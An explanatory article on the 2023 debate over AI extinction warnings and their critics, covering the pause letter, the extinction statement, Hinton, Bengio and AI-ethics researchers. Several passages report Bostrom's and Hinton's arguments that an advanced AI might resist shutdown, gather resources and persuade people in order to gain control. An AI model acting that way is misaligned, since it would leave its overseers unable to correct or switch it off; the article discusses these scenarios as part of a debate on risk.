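# Critics of Big Tech's Warnings about AI Risk: The 2023 Debate and What Followed

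## The researchers, groups and companies before 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some AI scientists objected, and so did civil-society groups and scholars who had spent years documenting the damage AI already does. They said that describing the danger this way served the companies, for instance by drawing attention away from the harm their products were doing to people now. The critics often speak of Big Tech, a loose name for the few firms, including Google and Microsoft, that have the computers, data and customers that large AI systems need. Most people in the dispute had taken their positions well before 2023.

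The debate centres on the large language model, a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. Engineers make one by feeding enormous amounts of writing to a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that later guesses improve. Increasing the size of these models greatly changed what they could do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text for Google's BERT in 2019, and 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier models mostly did the one job their makers had trained them for. GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise an article or write a poem when a user gave it an instruction or a few examples, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*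 (Burden and colleagues, 2023) describes.

Until late 2022, mainly programmers and researchers used large language models. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT, a model tuned for conversation, on a free public website, where anyone could see what the technology did. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and was plainly better. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. By the end of that month, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) had sorted the technology industry into camps by their views on the harms of AI.

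### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI safety study accidents, misuse and loss of control in advanced AI. The worry is much older than the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and might set off an "intelligence explosion" that far surpassed human intelligence. Burden and colleagues trace the organised effort to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build a safe superhuman AI. Only later did its work turn to the dangers of building one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought the subject to a wide audience.

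In this debate, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and it prevents anyone from interfering because that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom argues that a machine could be lethal without malice. Since staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, he writes, a capable enough machine might do both, no matter what its makers had asked for.

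Many of the field's supporters came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who hold that protecting the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist donor who could either save a thousand lives this year or make human extinction very slightly less likely may well choose to reduce the extinction risk, since extinction would also rule out everyone who might have lived over the following million years. Critics often attack this reasoning, and Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) call longtermism "a dangerous ideology" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. But the fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism, because somebody who expects an uncontrollable machine within ten years has reason enough to worry about people now alive.

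The early money came largely from rich individuals. A small part of James Martin's 2005 gift to Oxford started Bostrom's institute, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records $10 million from Musk to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. Musk also helped to found OpenAI in 2015, a non-profit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety started Anthropic in 2021. So some of the people most worried about superhuman AI were also building towards it, as their critics have often pointed out.

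AI ethics researchers study present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use: biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour, the use of creative work without consent, and the concentration of power. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) dates the field roughly to a 2014 workshop on fairness and accountability in machine learning. Its organisers worried about programs that help decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. Moritz Hardt, one of the founders, recalled that peers "thought it was silly to work on this" because they assumed humans were biased and algorithms were not.

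In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program used in American courtrooms wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though the program's maker disputed the analysis. Two years later Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but did badly on Black women, apparently because the training photographs showed too many men and too many white people. IBM and Microsoft, whose services were among those tested, issued contrite statements.

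Companies funded this field from early on. Simonite reports that Google and Microsoft were the only company sponsors of the 2016 workshop, and both hired its leading researchers. Independent experts in chemicals or mining distrust toxicologists on a company's payroll, but in AI, company employees did much of the research on harm.

By 2022 relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers were poor. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, wrote that the same laboratories had teams working on biased systems and teams working on uncontrollable ones, often with little regard for each other. The ethics researchers thought the safety researchers were neglecting real problems for imaginary ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed, writing that some people who work on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize, or just [do] not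 consider the immediate problems" (reprinted with Piper's article in Genetic Literacy Project, 2022). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI that year to work on safety, had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were two names for one thing, but soon learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, repeats Aaronson's remark but finds the hostility lopsided. He writes that safety researchers seldom complain about the ethicists' work, but are annoyed at being told to stop talking. His account is candid but partisan, since his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety.

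Neither "AI ethics" nor "AI safety" is a neutral label, since each also fits concerns or people in the other field. A man held in jail on the advice of faulty software has a safety complaint, and several prominent moral philosophers who write about AI are longtermists. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called talk of a "schism" between the fields ahistorical in a 2023 post that OODA Loop republished. The record supports her at least on the fields' origins. They grew up separately, with different founders and questions, even if Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas are right that their memberships now overlap.

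### The Stochastic Parrots paper and the departures from Google

Bender and Gebru were the two lead authors of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. By then, Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The paper asks whether language models can be too big, starting with their environmental impact. It cites an estimate that a single, unusually exhaustive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also asks who is harmed, noting that climate change threatens people in the Maldives and Sudan early and severely, while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

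Bender and colleagues also criticized the training data. Even a large slice of the internet doesn't represent everybody. OpenAI had collected the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the forum Reddit, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data can skew it further. The makers of one big collection discarded every page that contained any of some 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which removed writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Models trained on such material absorb its prejudices. Bender and colleagues cited earlier work in which BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. They added that biased output goes back onto the web, where people read it and later models train on it. They recommended gathering only as much text as a project can afford to document.

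The title comes from an argument about meaning. A language model is trained on the form of language, words and their order, but not on what the words are about. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the same case in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Weil retells in a magazine profile of Bender. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other asks for help against a bear, the octopus can't offer anything useful because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They saw the danger in readers supplying the meaning themselves. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning"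 as "attack them", with no outward sign that the translation was wrong.

These arguments do not depend on each other. People still disagree about whether language models understand anything, and models can now do far more than the word "parrot" suggests. But false or bigoted text does harm whether or not the model understands it.

Google managers objected to the paper before it was published. The company was already using a language model in its search engine. In late November 2020, by Simonite's account, the executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Kacholia also told Gebru's manager to read her a list of the paper's supposed faults without giving her a copy. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google would explain who had reviewed the work and how, and said she would otherwise leave once her team was ready. She also wrote to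 an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Dean's message beside Gebru's. She wrote that more than thirty researchers had received the draft for comment, and that the public relations and policy staff had known of the project before the writing began. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality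 of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). His account makes Dean's stated reason look unusual, though it is one man's experience. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell next, on 19 February 2021. It had suspended her in January, after she ran a script through her work email to collect notes on alleged discrimination. Google told Axios that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* came out that March and listed four authors, including Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides of the same title (2021) credit three more Google researchers whom the published paper does not name.

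The episode is evidence of how far a company will let its own staff criticise a product it depends on, though not of whether the paper was right about language models. Many researchers in AI ethics concluded that companies would tolerate little such criticism, and some of them had this in mind when they heard the executives' warnings in 2023.

### The public-interest organisations

A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI and its effects independently of the large companies. TIME describes its mix of research and community building as rare in Big Tech. Several similar groups already existed. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker set up in New York in 2017, publishes policy research on the power of technology companies. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League exposes biased AI systems and campaigns against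 them, often through film and art. Data & Society, also in New York, employs social scientists to study how data-driven technology affects work and daily life. European Digital Rights, a Brussels-based network of civil-liberties groups, presses the European Union to limit surveillance and the riskier uses of AI.

People in these groups judge AI companies by how they affect the public and want governments to regulate those companies. Many of the AI scientists who consider the case for existential risk technically weak differ from them in this, and some want hardly any regulation.

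The public-interest groups are also wary of rules that companies help to write, because these can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry rather than the public. For example, a city might ask its established taxi firms to design the safety test for new ones. If the firms choose a test that no newcomer can afford, passengers end up with higher fares and cabs no safer than before. This can happen without corruption, because the city may have nobody else to ask who knows about taxis.

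### Distraction as an older complaint

The charge that talk of future machines diverts attention from present ones was at least seven years old in 2023. Crawford and Calo (2016) made it in *Nature* after helping to organise four White House workshops on AI. They wrote that hypothetical cases had come to dominate public debate, above all the machine that ends up ruling or destroying us, while hospitals and courts were using AI systems whose lasting effects nobody had an agreed way to assess. In one of their examples, a program that predicted complications in pneumonia patients recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma made them more vulnerable. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records from which the program could have learned to flag them. Crawford and Calo show convincingly that deployed systems needed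 more study, but they do not measure whether fear of superintelligence was the reason those systems had received so little.

Gebru put it more bluntly the same year, after counting six Black people among 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference. She wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," and said she was more worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

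Chubb, Reed and Cowling found the complaint widespread among academics in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future about the stories the public hears. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from the opportunities of AI and from more varied voices. Several blamed Hollywood, and many blamed the technology companies. Chubb and colleagues say that they recorded what experts believe about public stories and did not study the stories themselves. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when one participant could dismiss human-level AI as a matter for science fiction.

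In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru argued that effective altruism's money and ideas were now steering AI research and had started a race to build harmful systems in the name of preventing harm. WIRED published the article on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

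## The warnings of 2023 and the replies to them

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) began the public dispute on 28 March. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the laboratories followed them. Work on existing models could continue.

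The letter raised both near-term and remote dangers. Its signatories asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda and take over jobs, and whether it should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humans. Such decisions, they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

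More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the next morning, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised its staff on the draft. Some of the names were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

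Many of the real signatories disagreed with what they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, sent 143 emails to early signatories, heard from 37 people and interviewed 21. Hardly any had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to get regulators' attention or to give companies an excuse to slow down. Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is very small and biased, but their findings are still a reason not to count every signature as an endorsement of the extinction scenario.

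The letter's first footnote caused much of the dispute. To support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, the institute cited twelve works, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is about the harm language models do without understanding anything. Bender replied on Twitter that the risks had never been about "too powerful A.I." but about such things as the concentration of power and damage to the supply of reliable information. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work was also cited, said that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that the cited researchers endorsed that one sentence, which was the sentence they objected to.

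On 31 March the four listed authors of the Stochastic Parrots paper published a joint reply. Gebru and colleagues named three ongoing harms that, in their view, the letter did nothing about:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms;
- synthetic text and images are spreading fast, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to know what to trust;
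- power is gathering in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

They blamed longtermism for the omission. The Future of Life Institute, they wrote, was broadly aligned with a vision in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people, and anyone thinking on that scale will tend to overlook a badly paid data worker. They were also angry about another footnote, in which the institute listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause. They pointed out that eugenics had done actual harm and was still doing so.

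Gebru and colleagues agreed with parts of the letter. They had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021, and they too thought unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. But they also objected to leaving the decisions to academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots. They asked for regulation that would require companies to tell people when they were looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, and be accountable for what their products produced.

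Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the present harms is slightly overstated, since its signatories worried about propaganda and asked for watermarks and liability. But the letter doesn't mention biased systems, underpaid workers or stolen art. The institute addressed some of these omissions in its FAQs, also dated 31 March, where it called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning". It added that it had supported the European Union's AI Act, and that nobody had to choose between present and future problems.

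Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, took a different line in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were concerns, but argued that in each case the signatories had picked a speculative danger over a real one. They worried less about deliberate propaganda than about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes: the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41. On work, they pointed to people who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT, rather than to the end of all jobs. On safety, they warned that hackers might trick an AI assistant into leaking its owner's data or shutting down a computer system well before anyone lost control of civilisation.

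Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause would not work, because a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. They preferred to regulate AI products one use at a time, as governments do with consumer goods. Their laptop example is good evidence that small models will spread, but the letter was aimed at the largest training runs. Only a handful of companies could afford those, and the institute suggested that a limit on computing power could define which runs had to stop. Stopping them would do little, however, if the danger comes mainly from the thousands of apps built on existing models, as Kapoor and Narayanan thought.

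The laboratories did not pause.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2012 he and two students had built a neural network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google then bought their company for $44 million. Hinton told the reporter, Cade Metz, that he had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but the larger language models of 2022 changed his mind. He suspected that what went on inside them was in some respects "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

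Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave a fuller argument at a conference two days later. Hinton began with a difference between brains and computers. Many copies of a model can run at once and share what each one learns, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. He then predicted that somebody would give such a system the ability to set its own subgoals, and that it would soon learn that having more control helps with almost any goal, much as Bostrom had argued. It would not need to act physically, because a machine that was much smarter than us and had read everything Machiavelli wrote could persuade people to act for it. Hinton said he had no solution, and that competition between companies and between countries made stopping unlikely. He did not blame his former employer, and *Hinton Leaves Google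 With Regrets*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a later tweet in which he said that Google had acted responsibly.

Meredith Whittaker had also left Google. She had organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to go. By 2023 Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" by a man who had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell when it was risky. Hinton had just told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, which Whittaker found stunning. She said present harms fall hardest on Black people, women,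 disabled people and people in insecure work, and are existential for them. She took Hinton's remark to mean that nothing counted as a threat to existence until it could hurt rich men like him.

Much of Whittaker's criticism concerns Hinton's conduct, and on that she has a case. A famous colleague's silence makes it easier for a company to punish employees who speak up. Hinton was not indifferent to military AI, though. Metz reports that he had left an American university for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. Whether he was right about the machines is a separate question. On that, Whittaker said that there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", but Hinton's argument does not require it, because a machine that pursues a goal skilfully could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Her other reply, that people can still unplug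 the servers, does address his argument, and the two of them disagree about whether a very persuasive machine would prevent people from doing so.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). The organisers showed it to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, before it reached the big laboratories.

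Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, but the heads of three of them signed the extinction statement. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specifically noted that Meta's leaders had not. Mobile World Live recalled that LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, had recently tweeted that the most common reaction among AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming".

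The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was kept short because a long menu of policies would have divided the many people in the industry who were worried but said so only in private. He chose the word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people, according to Will Douglas Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, which Low (2023) reproduced in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

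Even so, people read the sentence in different ways. In one case, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it and two days later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", which Hendrycks had chosen to prevent misunderstanding.

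Critics answered within hours. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute DAIR, told Popular Science (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*) that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Bender compared its signers to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, a cartoon in which the monster usually turns out to be a man in a mask with something to hide. She thought the "AI bros" were hiding data theft and wasted energy, among other things. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that executives might like the text because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Signing did commit them to nothing, but this doesn't show that they were insincere, since a worried executive could sign such a sentence as easily as a cynical one.

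Goudarzi (2023) responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock. She wrote that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, and asked why its makers keep releasing and improving it if they are so frightened of it.

Replying on Twitter to the charge of distraction, Hendrycks wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. In the press release he recalled that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and argued that institutions should be ready before the danger arrives. The critics did not accept that attention could be divided so easily among several risks. In June the journal *Nature* sided with them in its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023).

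### The reply by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan

The most careful reply to the extinction statement was *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the same day by the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI educator Jeremy Howard, and Narayanan. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would go rogue and kill everyone, but they did not think preventing this was a global priority.

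They began with people misusing AI, although "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own. Whatever such a machine could do, a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do much earlier. For example, if an AI system could one day design a deadly virus by itself, a weaker one could presumably help a terrorist design it first. This is a strong reason to start with misuse, but a weaker reason to set loss of control aside, because nobody would learn to control a machine that had its own plans by keeping AI away from terrorists.

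Lazar and colleagues were most worried about the people in charge of AI. They wrote that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from those who used them to gather wealth and power, and that the company heads who had signed the statement were in the best position to do the same with AI. The rules these executives had proposed would, in their view, strengthen that position. They compared the executives to a Prometheus who wants to profit from bringing fire and also to be trusted as the firefighter. The comparison is an argument against letting the companies write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether AI will cause a disaster. It also doesn't fit the university scientists who signed the statement, since they had no AI company to protect.

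In their view, a global "priority" has to be urgent as well as important, and they questioned whether extinction by AI was as urgent as other threats. In May 2023 the pandemic was not over, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war a current threat, and climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very likely already begun.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories really believed existing systems, or the next ones, might wipe us out, the executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and demand that they be scrapped. Since none of them was doing this, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific breakthrough that nobody could predict. Schneier, one of the signatories, wrote that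 he agreed.

The test reveals an awkward gap between what the executives said and what they did, but it is not a reliable guide to what they believed. Someone can think a catastrophe is close and keep building the technology because they expect a less careful rival to build it anyway. Hinton told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". That may well be a bad excuse, but people do act on it. The test also leaves out preparation time, since a danger ten years away can be urgent now if it takes ten years to prepare for it.

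Lazar and colleagues argued that if runaway AI was distant, governments should first deal with the harm they could already reduce. They doubted that a society that neglected its current AI problems would cope with later ones. They wanted extreme risks to stay in the conversation without dominating it, and they favoured institutions that could handle present harms and adapt as new ones appeared. They also wanted someone to ask the public whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building superhuman AI at all. In that respect they went further than the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement left open whether anyone should build it.

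### Bengio's reasons

Bengio did not think the danger was distant. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he published that August, describes how he came to this view. Around 2019 he read Russell's book on the control of superhuman machines and followed the argument, but did not feel that it concerned his own work. Human-level AI still seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. By his account GPT-4 reasoned even better, although its design had probably not changed in any fundamental way. He now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the pause letter partly because he feared that bad actors with little money or skill could use such models to cause a catastrophe.

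In June he had set out the danger as a chain of events that other people could put their own numbers on. In Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he asked for four probabilities, assuming that governments made no relevant changes to the rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company can afford;
- B: given A, someone will deliberately order such a system to do something catastrophic;
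- C: given A, someone will carelessly set up such a system so that it acts on its own with dangerous goals;
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C occurs, if the two are independent. If, for illustration, A has a probability of 50 per cent, B and C 20 per cent each, and D 90 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.1, or 1.8 per cent. Lowering D, the chance that existing defences work, to 50 per cent raises the risk to 9 per cent. Nobody had good data for these probabilities, so the formula can't settle the argument, but it helps show which of them people disagree about. When LeCun talks about the off switch, for example, he is in effect giving D a very high value.

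Bengio justifies acting on such shaky estimates by distinguishing science from policy. He cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution makes sense for a scientist deciding what to publish, but Bengio argues that people responsible for public safety should behave more like Szilard.

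Bengio also rejected the idea that he had to choose between present and future victims. He had worked on guidelines for responsible AI since 2017, and his FAQ mentions discrimination and the concentration of power as harms already under way. He wanted one set of rules, based on human rights, to address both present and future harms. Gebru's complaint about longtermists who ignore living people therefore doesn't apply to him. The theory that the warnings were a sales pitch doesn't fit him either, since he wrote that it was painful to think he might have spent his career contributing to something so destructive. His sincerity doesn't make him right, and he warned readers that his own judgement might be biased.

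### Three groups of critics

The critics of these warnings wanted very different things from governments.

The public-interest critics wanted strong regulation soon. Besides Gebru, Bender and Whittaker, they included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who had worked with her on tests of commercial face-analysis systems. Raji complained that June that science fiction "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects this and similar remarks. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, had likewise said of the pause letter, in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". These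 critics generally gave the extinction argument little or no credit. Whittaker told a Berlin audience in June that there was no evidence of a coming "malevolent superintelligence", and when a journalist asked her afterwards about good uses of today's AI, she would not name one.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar largely agreed with this group about what was urgent, but they accepted that some long-term risk was real and objected to the priority it was given. Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", though in a tweet in the same article he grants that they are "valid long-term concerns" that people keep using to divert attention from present harms. He and Kapoor also worried that talk of catastrophe would lead companies to close their models to outside researchers, which would make security flaws harder to find. By 2025 the two had developed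 their view into a general account of AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They meant that AI could bring great change without being a separate species that might take over.

LeCun and Andrew Ng worked in the industry and feared regulation. Ng had co-founded Google's AI laboratory and now ran a company, Landing AI. LeCun's employer, Meta, had built LLaMA, the model behind the laptop version that Kapoor and Narayanan described. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that LeCun, in Paris on 13 June, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he said that this was many years off, that people would be able to switch off the data centre that housed them, and that engineers could decide not to build a design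 they found unsafe. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930. Engineers had not invented turbojets yet, he argued, and once they had, they made them extremely reliable. He opposed rules that would keep research "under lock and key".

Bengio answered a similar comparison, with the Wright brothers, in his FAQ. He wrote that more than 100 million people were already using these systems, so the aeroplane was in the air with passengers on board. He also thought that laws take so long to write that governments had to start before the design was final. Bengio and LeCun, who were old colleagues, debated each other in Toronto that June, at the Munk Debate. LeCun had earlier told Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI had any significant chance of killing us all, according to *Transcript and brief response to Twitter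 conversation* on the forum LessWrong. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". Bengio and Hinton then both signed the extinction statement.

Ng called the proposed pause "a terrible idea" the day after the letter came out, arguing that new AI was helping people in medicine and education and that governments should not halt technologies they did not understand. He was more tentative about extinction. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), an open letter to his readers that June, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause it, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and so would talk to people who disagreed with him. By October, TheWrap reported in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, he was accusing large companies of spreading the fear of extinction to hold back open-source rivals.

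Ng's June letter also shows how odd the alliance against the warnings was. He cited in support both Bender, who wanted companies to answer for what their models produced, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Meyer (2023) had already noted in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that Andreessen and Whittaker agreed that the fear of extinction was unscientific but drew opposite conclusions about what to do with the industry. The argument that Altman gained by sounding frightened applies inside this alliance as well. By the same reasoning, Meta gained by sounding calm, since strict limits on releasing models would have hurt its business.

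Press reports could obscure these differences. In July, an ABC News article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted both LeCun and Myers West as doubting the threat of extinction. But LeCun wanted governments to leave AI research alone, while Myers West wanted them to start enforcing the law against the companies doing it.

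## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for the harm AI already does. People who agreed on little else, including whether to regulate AI, often made this complaint about the warnings of 2023. Evidence can count for or against this causal claim, but few who argued about it that year offered any.

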